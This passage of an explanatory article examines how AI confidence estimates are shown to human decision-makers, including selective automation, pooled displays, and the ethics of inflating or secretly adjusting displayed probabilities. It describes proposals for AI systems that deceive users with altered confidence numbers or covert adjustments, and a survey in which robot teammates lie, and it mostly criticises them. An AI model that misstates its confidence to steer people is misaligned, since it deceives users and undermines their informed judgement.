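| People see the full estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
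| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its full estimate for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Selective automation (the last two rows) raised accuracy by more than 2 points compared with showing people every estimate. Also showing people the AI's estimates in the cases left to them added only another 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. V is almost flat between 33% and 69%, so people do about equally well whether they see 45% or 60%. The AI's estimates were informative mostly in the cases where people used them poorly.

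Automation also saved time. Participants averaged 45 seconds per statement when they saw every estimate and about 20 seconds when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, counting automated statements as zero seconds.

### When the curve gives the wrong prediction

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the confidence they see, not on which cases the designer merged to produce it. People shown 70% should therefore be equally accurate whether the AI's estimate was 70% for every statement or 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half.

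This can fail badly when people and the AI share evidence. Suppose a person has exactly the same information as the AI, and the screen shows 50% for every statement. If the AI's actual estimates are also 50%, the person can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. If the AI's actual estimates are 100% for half of the statements and 0% for the rest, the person already knows every answer and will be right 100% of the time.

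In fact-checking, people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated after accounting for whether each statement was true, and the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without AI estimates, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. The method would be riskier in radiology, where the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray.

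### How exaggeration compares

The same data allow a comparison with inflated confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which false confidence numbers would maximize correct answers if people responded to them as they had to calibrated ones. The resulting display shows 100% for every estimate of 75% or more and 0% for every estimate of 32% or less.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People see the honest estimate for every case | 73.5% |
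| People see the exaggerated estimate and take it at face value | 74.7% |
| People see the exaggerated estimate and have learned what it means | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see the honest estimate for the rest | 75.1% |

Exaggerating the AI's confidence raises accuracy at first because most people follow an AI that appears certain, so the effect is nearly the same as automation. Once people learn what the numbers mean, they do slightly worse than with the honest display because they can no longer tell an estimate of 76% from one of 99%. Selective automation improves accuracy more from the start and does not depend on misleading people. These results are calculated from the July responses, and nobody actually saw the exaggerated numbers.

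Fitting the displayed number to each user's own confidence could also have added little. The best method the researchers found for combining participants' stated probabilities with the AI's estimates reached 75.3% accuracy, barely above selective automation.

### Why merging helped loan specialists

The experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong had the opposite result for merging. They asked 149 loan specialists to approve or deny real past applications based on whether they expected the borrower to repay on time. Some specialists saw the AI's probability of repayment, some saw only whether it was above a threshold, and some saw no AI output. Those who saw only whether the probability was above 50% were 4 points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact probability. Thresholds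 of 30% and 70% worked less well.

Merging confidence levels can help someone who gives too much weight to their own view. Suppose a specialist puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 30%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the specialist averages the two. The result is 45%, so the specialist denies the loan. If the screen shows only "above 50%", and 80% of applicants in that group repay, the specialist arrives at 55% and approves it. Merging can also backfire, because a specialist who starts at 10% would approve an applicant after seeing 95% but not after seeing "above 50%".

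The change helped on balance because the specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's estimate, so overriding it tended to make their decisions worse. The fact-checkers did have such information, and a display that led them to follow the AI more often would also have left some of it unused. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best display for a designer who only wants people to agree with the AI, they too arrived at two levels, divided at about 52%.

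The two-level display improved decisions by 4 points compared with showing specialists the probability. This closed about 40% of the gap to the best possible decisions, leaving roughly 6 points. In this experiment, the best possible decisions came from following the AI every time, so automation would have closed the rest.

### Changing the advice instead of the confidence

Another approach leaves any displayed probability alone and changes the recommended action. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows an algorithm's recommendations only part of the time and otherwise acts as before:

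actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

Here θ is the adherence level, the share of the time that the person follows the advice. Ignoring it can make good advice harmful when decisions come in sequence. In an example adapted from theirs, a new treatment is slightly better than the usual one, but only with a follow-up that the doctor is not in the habit of giving. If the doctor follows each piece of advice half the time, the results are:

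| Treatment | Follow-up | Share of patients | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 50% | 0.50 |
| New | Recommended | 25% | 0.55 |
| New | Doctor's habitual choice | 25% | −0.45 |

The average benefit is 0.275, little more than half what patients would get without the algorithm's advice. The algorithm should recommend the new treatment only if the doctor follows each recommendation more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, it should recommend the usual treatment, even though the new one would be better with perfect adherence. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) extends this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns what to recommend by trial and error.

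People often follow a decision tool's advice only some of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by about 6%. They also report that at the online retailer Alibaba, researchers adjusted the recommended box size for orders on which warehouse workers were likely to ignore the advice. Overrides fell by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.

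The formula treats the person's deviations as a fixed habit, but some are well informed. Some of Alibaba's workers chose smaller boxes because they could see that an item would fold, which the algorithm didn't account for. A designer who knows only how often people override the advice can't tell useful corrections from mistakes. V(x) avoids this problem because it measures whether people's decisions are right, not whether they agree with the AI.

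### The price of removing people, and of keeping them

Selective automation gave the best results in fact-checking, but nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. If the AI decides 100 cases at a calibrated 95% confidence, about five decisions will be wrong. Human review of the confident decisions would not have improved fact-checking on average, because the fact-checkers would have overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Review might help where the AI makes mistakes that are obvious to a person, such as misreading a badly cropped photograph.

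Automation also relies on the AI staying calibrated. If new kinds of cases arrive and its 95% estimates become right only 80% of the time, people are unlikely to notice, because they aren't deciding those cases. A designer could guard against this by sending a random sample of high-confidence cases to people and checking the outcomes, though this would use up some of the time saved.

People may also behave differently once they know that the AI has removed some cases. Agarwal and colleagues considered a policy in which the AI automatically approves statements it rates as more than 58% likely to be true. People who know this should become more suspicious of the remaining statements. The researchers predicted that they would judge 65.3% of those statements correctly, compared with 61.2% if they judged each one as before. This improvement requires the designer to tell people how the AI selects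 their cases.

In some fields, the law or the risk of lawsuits makes full automation impractical. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that mortgage lenders remain liable for the loans they approve, even when an automated system recommends them. They add that a decision by an opaque algorithm is hard to defend against a claim of discrimination. For these lenders, a simpler honest display may be the best available option, even if the AI alone would be more accurate.

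Requiring a person to make every decision has costs too. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, analyses a designer and a decision-maker who disagree about when to act. Suppose a child-protection agency wants to investigate any report with at least a 30% chance of harm, but a social worker investigates only at 50% or more. For a report that the algorithm puts at 40%, the right choice depends on what the social worker knows:

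- If the social worker's own information would change the estimate to either 20% or 70%, the agency would agree with the decision in both cases, so the social worker should decide.
- If it would change the estimate only to 35% or 45%, the social worker would never investigate, although the agency always would. The agency should act on the algorithm's estimate.

Xu proves that letting the person decide is strictly better only when the designer would make the same decision after seeing the person's information. Always leaving the decision to a person can therefore make some decisions worse. When the designer and the person disagree about when to act, showing the person the most informative prediction is not always best.

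The cost of keeping people in charge of every case also grows as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate for the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
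| Share of cases left to people under that policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, the result is 1.6 points lower when people decide every case than with selective automation. With the newer model, the predicted gap is 3.7 points, and people improve on the AI alone by only 0.3 points. This prediction assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. If they trusted the newer model more, the gap would be smaller.

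## Whether adjusted confidence deceives or manipulates

Inflating the AI's displayed confidence makes the number false, unlike merging confidence levels or automating some decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues, who proposed inflation, ask whether changing the AI's confidence misleads the user, and agree that in their experiments it can. They write that they wanted to show why designers should model human behaviour, not to propose a method for practical use. But later in the paper they argue that the method could be used in practice once designers have an accurate model of how people use advice. A better model would make the display more effective, but it wouldn't make the number any truer, so it doesn't answer the objection they had accepted.

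In another reply, co-author James Zou told Stanford HAI that an overconfident AI could lead someone to abandon a right answer, but that such errors are inevitable because a fallible human makes the final decision. However, the extra errors caused by inflating the displayed confidence are avoidable, and the person makes the final decision using a number that the designer has altered.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a benefit from a miscalibrated display but rejects covert misreporting. It proposes that the model's calibrated probability stay available and be described accurately. Any altered signal would be separate, with an explicit label, a specific purpose and some form of oversight.

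### Lying, deceiving and manipulating

On the traditional philosophical definition, people lie when they state something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Some philosophers count a knowingly false statement as a lie even if the speaker does not want to mislead anyone. Deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, which a true statement can also do. For example, a seller can deceive a buyer without lying by truthfully saying that a car passed its last inspection but not mentioning that its brakes have since failed.

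Philosophers agree less about manipulation. On a common view, manipulators get around a person's ability to weigh reasons, or exploit weaknesses in it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about the ethics of technology, stress that the influence is hidden. All these terms describe what people do, so they apply to the designer or company behind a display. Whether the displayed number is false depends partly on how it is labeled.

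Suppose the system's unadjusted estimate is 70%, but every user sees "85% likely to be Baroque". The designer believes this is false and wants users to rely on the advice more than they would at 70%. Anyone who takes the number at face value forms a false belief. This is deception and, on the traditional definition, a lie. It is still deception if the designer cares only about the final answer, because the adjustment changes the answers of users who read the number by giving them a false belief about the probability.

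A display that corrects for misperception is harder to classify. The designer shows 91% so that users will believe the correct figure of 80%. The displayed number is false but is meant to produce a true belief, so it is a lie only on the broader definition.

An AI's displayed confidence can be calibrated separately for each level of the user's own confidence. The number is then accurate for the cases in which it appears, but it already takes the user's confidence into account, and a doctor who isn't told this may count their own view twice. A designer who foresees this mistake and still leaves out the explanation comes close to deceiving the doctor, even though the number is accurate.

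Pooling can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a system estimates a 65% chance of a condition for half its patients and 95% for the other half, but shows 80% for all of them. The label "80% of patients in this category have the condition" is true, but "the AI's estimate for this patient is 80%" is false because the software has already calculated either 65% or 95% for that patient.

### If people hear 90% as 80%

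The best defence of showing a false number is that people do not take it literally. If users react to 90% as though it were 80%, the AI has to show 90% for them to believe the true figure of 80%. Similarly, British writers once used "billion" for a million million, so an American who meant 1,000,000,000 had to write "a thousand million" for British readers to understand the right number. Vodrahalli and colleagues make a similar argument when they suggest that people may not fully absorb what 70% means.

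This defence justifies an adjusted number only if it leads the user to believe the honest estimate. The 2022 curve was designed to improve final answers, whatever users came to believe. The same method could exaggerate the AI's confidence even for people who read probabilities perfectly, if they think too highly of their own answers. A designer who relies on the defence has to measure what people believe after seeing the number. Existing models differ even on whether people read 80% as more or less than 80%.

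Some readers also take numbers literally. Under the prospect-theory weights from the rain and loan experiments, people treat a displayed 80% as 68% and a displayed 91% as 80%. Suppose half of the users misread numbers in this way and the other half read them correctly:

| Display for an honest 80% | Users who misread numbers | Users who read them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Believe 68%, 12 points too low | Believe 80% |
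| 91% | Believe 80% | Believe 91%, 11 points too high |

The correction barely reduces the total error and mostly moves it from people who misread percentages to people who understand them. It also changes who is responsible, because a user who goes wrong with the 91% display has believed a false statement instead of misreading the true 80%. Correcting the number separately for each user would avoid moving the error, but two colleagues would then see different numbers for the same case, based on the same evidence.

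The adjusted number may also reach people who never used the display. If a hospital stores 91% in place of a calibrated estimate of 80%, an auditor who checks 1,000 such predictions will find about 800 of them right and conclude that the system is badly overconfident. A court examining a missed diagnosis would read that the AI had been 91% sure, not 80%.

Confidence adjusted to correct for people's misperception produces errors when they use it in calculations. If a plan depends on two independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 64%. If the AI displays 91% for each, the same calculation gives 83%. A warehouse manager who plans for mistakes in 1,000 such predictions would prepare for 90 of them instead of 200.

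The hospital could store the original estimate and show the adjusted one only on the screen. That protects audits and calculations until someone copies the displayed number into a referral letter. Typographers openly make a similar correction when they draw a round O slightly taller than an H so that the two look equally tall. Nobody minds because people don't use letters as measurements, as they do probabilities. A picture of ten patients with eight shaded might correct some misreading without printing a false number.

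### Influence, consent and the choice of goal

A display can manipulate people even if it contains no false statements, for example by showing true numbers only when they favour the designer's preferred choice. One sign of manipulation is influence that works without giving the person a better reason. In the small painting experiment, markers that always showed the same confidence seemed to help as much as the fitted curve. If that result holds, much of the effect came from pressure to follow the AI rather than information about its certainty.

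Tailoring a false number to the individual makes this problem worse. In the theoretical part of the 2022 paper, the ideal confidence to display to someone who is 80% sure of their answer can be just above 80%, the lowest number that will make them give it up. Vodrahalli and colleagues imagine a designer who knows exactly how an individual uses advice and can correct for that person's biases. The person would then see whatever number it took to overcome their resistance in each case.

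A number calibrated to the user's own confidence also depends on what the user thinks, but for a different reason. The doctor's opinion is evidence about the patient, so it changes the true probability. A doctor who learns how the system calculates the number has a good reason to follow that number.

People might agree in advance to an adjusted display. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, are unsure how such consent would work with AI. They compare it to medicine and ask what a patient consents to if the doctor withholds part of the truth. They cite the British case Chester v Afshar, in which the court found against a surgeon who had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. She did not have to prove that she would have refused surgery if warned.

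Inflating displayed confidence can hide small risks. Adding 1 to the log-odds turns a 98% chance of a safe outcome into 99.3%, so a 2% risk appears as 0.7%. Consent to the adjustment is more plausible when users choose its goal, know that the numbers are adjusted, and can turn it off.

Without consent, a designer who overrides people's judgement for their own good is acting paternalistically. Swaminathan and Danks (2023), in *When Can My AI Lie?*, argue that this objection does not straightforwardly apply when the benefit goes to someone else. In their hypothetical example, a clinician's racial bias keeps some patients from getting the care they need. A decision-support system secretly presents symptoms as more or less severe to offset the bias. They consider this permissible under five conditions:

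- There is good reason to believe that the user's bias harms the person whom the decision affects.
- There is good reason to believe that this person would consent to the deception if they knew about it in advance.
- The adjustment has a realistic prospect of achieving its moral aim.
- It involves as little deception as possible.
- The system tries to minimise the deception's negative effects.

The list does not include the clinician's consent. Suppose a clinician orders a scan at 60% for most patients, but only at 80% for one group. The system could show 80% whenever its actual estimate for a patient in that group is 60%, and the patient would get the scan. But an unbiased colleague on the next shift would also see 80%, and might choose a riskier treatment than a 60% chance justifies.

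A rule that every patient at 60% or above gets a scan would help the same patients without displaying a false number. If such a rule is practical, the secret adjustment fails the requirement to deceive as little as possible. Swaminathan and Danks point out that doctors' duty to report deficient colleagues has done little to address clinicians' biases, but reporting is only one of the remedies that don't require secrecy.

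Someone also has to choose the goal of the adjustment. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their choice of loss function as arbitrary and suggest choosing a different one where a mistake would have serious consequences. A hospital that wants fewer scans and a patient who fears a missed cancer would choose different loss functions, so they would get different numbers for the same X-ray. With a calibrated display, they can agree that the chance is 10% and still disagree about what to do. An adjusted number already includes one side's preference, and the other side cannot see that preference in it.

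### Announcing the adjustment

A common moral test is whether the people responsible for a practice could defend it publicly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adopted a version of this test, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls, in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Swaminathan and Danks suggest something similar, that the system check whether it could justify its output to a group of reasonable people, such as a professional association or a court. For confidence displays, it is also worth asking whether the display would still work after the announcement:

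| Display | What the designer would have to announce | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated for everyone | "We raise the AI's confidence so that you will follow it more often" | Users who know the formula reverse it, and others discount the number by guesswork |
| Corrected for misperception | "We show 91% for 80%, because most people read 91% as 80%" | Users may convert 91% back to 80%, and then misread the 80% |
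| Conditioned on the user | "This number already takes your own rating into account" | The display works better, because fewer users count their own view twice |
| Pooled | "80% of cases in this category turn out positive" | The display works as before |

The correction could still work after users are told about it if their misreading is automatic, just as an optical illusion persists after people learn about it. This would need testing. Inflating confidence is the least likely to keep working, because its benefit depends on users not knowing what the number means.

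Chakraborti and Kambhampati ran a survey that included a kind of publicity test. Their 147 online participants imagined searching a building for victims after an earthquake. Some had a human teammate, some had a robot teammate, and some judged a robot's behaviour toward a human. They rated whether it was acceptable to mislead the teammate for the good of the team, and then whether it was still acceptable if the teammate would probably find out:

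| Way of misleading the teammate | Effect of likely discovery on approval |
|---|---|
| Falsely reporting that an area is already searched, to steer the teammate elsewhere | Little change, with opinion still divided |
| Falsely saying that one door is blocked, instead of listing all the obstacles behind a detour | The positive response disappeared, except toward a robot teammate |
| Blocking the teammate's route, so that they have to open a locked door the participant needs | Approval fell, but stayed higher toward a robot teammate |

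Opinions were split, with few people in the middle. A true but simplified explanation was much more popular than the lies. Participants could explain the detour by saying that two parts of the building were not connected on the map, which was true, although they had not used this fact in their planning. With a human teammate, only 15% objected to it and more than half approved. Like this explanation, a pooled display leaves out detail but remains true.

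Designers can learn little about users' consent from the survey, because participants either imagined misleading someone or watched a robot do it, and none took the place of the person being misled. The lies in the scenarios also had a practical excuse, because the team had little capacity for communication. In a later version, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*) note that sending the teammate the correct information was feasible, but that the lie might be shorter. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly suggests white lies when an exact explanation would take too long to communicate or process. This excuse doesn't apply to confidence displays, because an unadjusted percentage takes up no more room than an adjusted one.

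### Nudges and benevolent deception

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their adjustment as a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that steers people's choices without removing options or significantly changing incentives. An inflated confidence score fits this definition, since users can still ignore the advice. But a familiar nudge, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, does not require a false statement, and the employer can tell employees about it.

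A designer could also nudge users honestly, by printing the AI's recommendation in large type with a calibrated confidence of 70% underneath. The constant markers worked in the painting experiment, which suggests that a prominent recommendation might provide much of the benefit. But those markers also showed high confidence, so the two effects would have to be tested separately.

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, defend some deception more directly. They define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and ignored its positive uses. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* gives several examples:

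- When early electronic telephone exchanges misdialled, they put the call through to the wrong number instead of revealing the fault. Most callers assumed that they had made the mistake and redialled.
- Some amusement parks overstate the waiting time for rides.
- Experimental rehabilitation robots under-report how much force patients exert, to help them get past a learned sense of weakness.

The telephone callers had to redial whether or not they knew the cause. The amusement park sign can change a decision, because a family might skip a ride they would have had time for. The rehabilitation robot most resembles the cautious display in the blood-cell study, because its misleading number serves a training goal that the patient shares.

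According to Pacific Standard, Adar looked for a clear line between deception that benefits users and deception that benefits a system's owner while harming users. Inflated confidence is hard to classify this way because the same adjustment can help some users and harm others.

Medical ethics sets a stricter standard. Chakraborti and Kambhampati report that doctors should limit placebos to rare cases in which the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. Inflated confidence would often fail the second condition. In fact-checking, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about was predicted to raise accuracy more than exaggerating its confidence would. Placebos also depend on patients' trust, which weakens as people learn that doctors use them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm.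 An AI's confident mistakes can also reduce trust in it, even on unrelated questions.

*Truthful AI* (2021) acknowledges that strict honesty standards would rule out some beneficial falsehoods, but argues that caveats, refusals to comment and carefully monitored exceptions can greatly reduce that loss. For example, readers benefit from fiction even though they know it isn't true. A trainee could likewise practise with cautious confidence scores labelled "adjusted for training".

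A designer can also withhold the number instead of inflating it, but has to do so consistently. If a display hides the AI's confidence only when it is below 60%, users can soon work out that a blank means low confidence.

People's expectations of the setting also matter. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* examines negotiation, where cultural norms affect whether a party is inviting the other's trust. Someone selling a used car, for example, may expect buyers to doubt the asking price. A confidence display, by contrast, is there to help users decide how far to trust the advice.

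### The rain forecasts of The Weather Channel

The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, showed millions of people probabilities of precipitation that were too high. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared its forecasts with recorded rain and snow at 42 locations over 14 months, starting in November 2004. When the same-day forecast was 20%, the most common value, it rained or snowed only 5.5% of the time. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Across all same-day forecasts, the average probability was 23.2%, and precipitation followed 18.0% of the time.

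The usual explanation is that forecasters wanted to avoid complaints. In *the weatherman is not a moron*, Curry (2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that people don't mind an unexpectedly dry day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Silver quoted Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, as saying the company would "probably be in trouble" if the forecast had "zero bias in precipitation".

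Rose had also helped Bickel and Kim understand the company's procedures, but they suggest a technical cause instead. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly, and software adjusted the underlying weather values to match. The software counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. This could have produced too many forecasts of 20% without anyone intending to mislead the public. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that worried about complaints would have had little reason to fix the software.

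Another claim about motives fits the data less well. Marginal Revolution's *What’s the chance of rain?* (2012) quotes Silver's book as saying that commercial forecasters rarely predict exactly 50%, because it might seem indecisive, and instead flip a coin to choose 40% or 60%. Bickel and Kim's counts allow a check:

| Forecast made | Times it was 40% | Times it was 50% | Times it was 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
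| Same day | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| Two days ahead | 900 | 457 | 936 |
| Eight days ahead | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |

The Weather Channel avoided 50% most in its forecasts for eight days ahead, where human forecasters rarely intervened, and it favoured 60% there more heavily than a coin flip would have. It did not avoid 50% in its same-day forecasts. The company might still have designed its software to avoid 50%, but these figures do not show why.

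The bias was also less consistent in later years. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day probabilities were on average 3.2 percentage points too high from October to March, but only 0.6 points too high from April to September. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were about 2 to 5 points too low. Across all forecast lengths, it rained in California and Nevada on about 16% of the occasions when the forecast was 20%. These figures don't rule out a wish to avoid complaints, but they don't look like the result of a constant policy of exaggerating rain.

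In a version of the misperception defence, Gizmodo's *why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* says that forecasters show a 10% chance of rain as 20% because people ignore 10%. Under prospect-theory weights, however, people treat 10% as about 17%, so a designer who wanted to convey 10% would have to show a lower number. People may well ignore a 10% chance of rain, but that can be sensible if getting wet would not matter much.

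The exaggeration can cost people money if they use the forecast in calculations. Suppose a builder can spend $100 to cover a site and prevent $1,000 of rain damage. Covering it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, so on 100 days with a forecast of 20%, the builder spends $10,000. If it rains on 5.5% of those days, leaving the site uncovered would have cost about $5,500. A picnicker who hates getting wet may welcome the extra caution, but the forecaster has imposed it on the builder too. Bickel and colleagues think most people probably take forecasts at face value, because few would know how to correct them.

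### Vendors who gain from seeming certain

A company that sells AI advice has similar reasons to avoid seeming indecisive. Students in the financial-adviser experiments tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and people solving logic puzzles rated confident advice as more useful. Suppose two vendors sell systems that are right 80% of the time, but one shows 80% confidence and the other shows 90%. In a short trial, buyers may well prefer the second. Chakraborti and Kambhampati warn that commercial products are likely to be biased towards maximising the maker's profits, which can conflict with what the customer wants.

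Research on uncalibrated displays could give such a vendor a respectable reason for something it already wanted to do. The theory calls for lowering the displayed confidence in some cases, especially when users' own answers are better than the AI's, so a vendor that only raises it deserves suspicion. A buyer could also ask for the unadjusted estimate in every past case, the formula that changed it and the goal behind the formula. Separate results for the most accurate users would show whether they did worse even as the average improved.

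### Honesty rules for AI models

Some developers have written honesty rules for models that state their own confidence in conversation. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It rules out white lies and false impressions created on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing. Anthropic also says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It adopts a form of publicity test, treating influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

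Under these rules, Claude should not say 85% when its estimate is 70%, even if hearing 85% would lead the user to a better decision. The ban on white lies also seems to rule out saying 90% when the estimate is 80%, even to someone who would hear 90% as 80%. Claude could instead say 80% and add that about one in five such answers will be wrong. The rules cover sincere assertions, so they would not apply to an openly fictional exercise, such as role-play that the user has set up.

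In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. They include honesty and transparency, and human agency, both of which weigh against secretly pushing users toward the AI's answer. Under the 2025 editions, which were more specific about uncertainty, models should by default not mislead users through false statements or by leaving out important facts, and should express uncertainty when it could affect a user's decision.

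Both documents are about how a model behaves and do not directly cover separate software that changes the model's estimate before it reaches the screen. A company could therefore take an honest 70% estimate from a model that follows these rules and show its users 85%.
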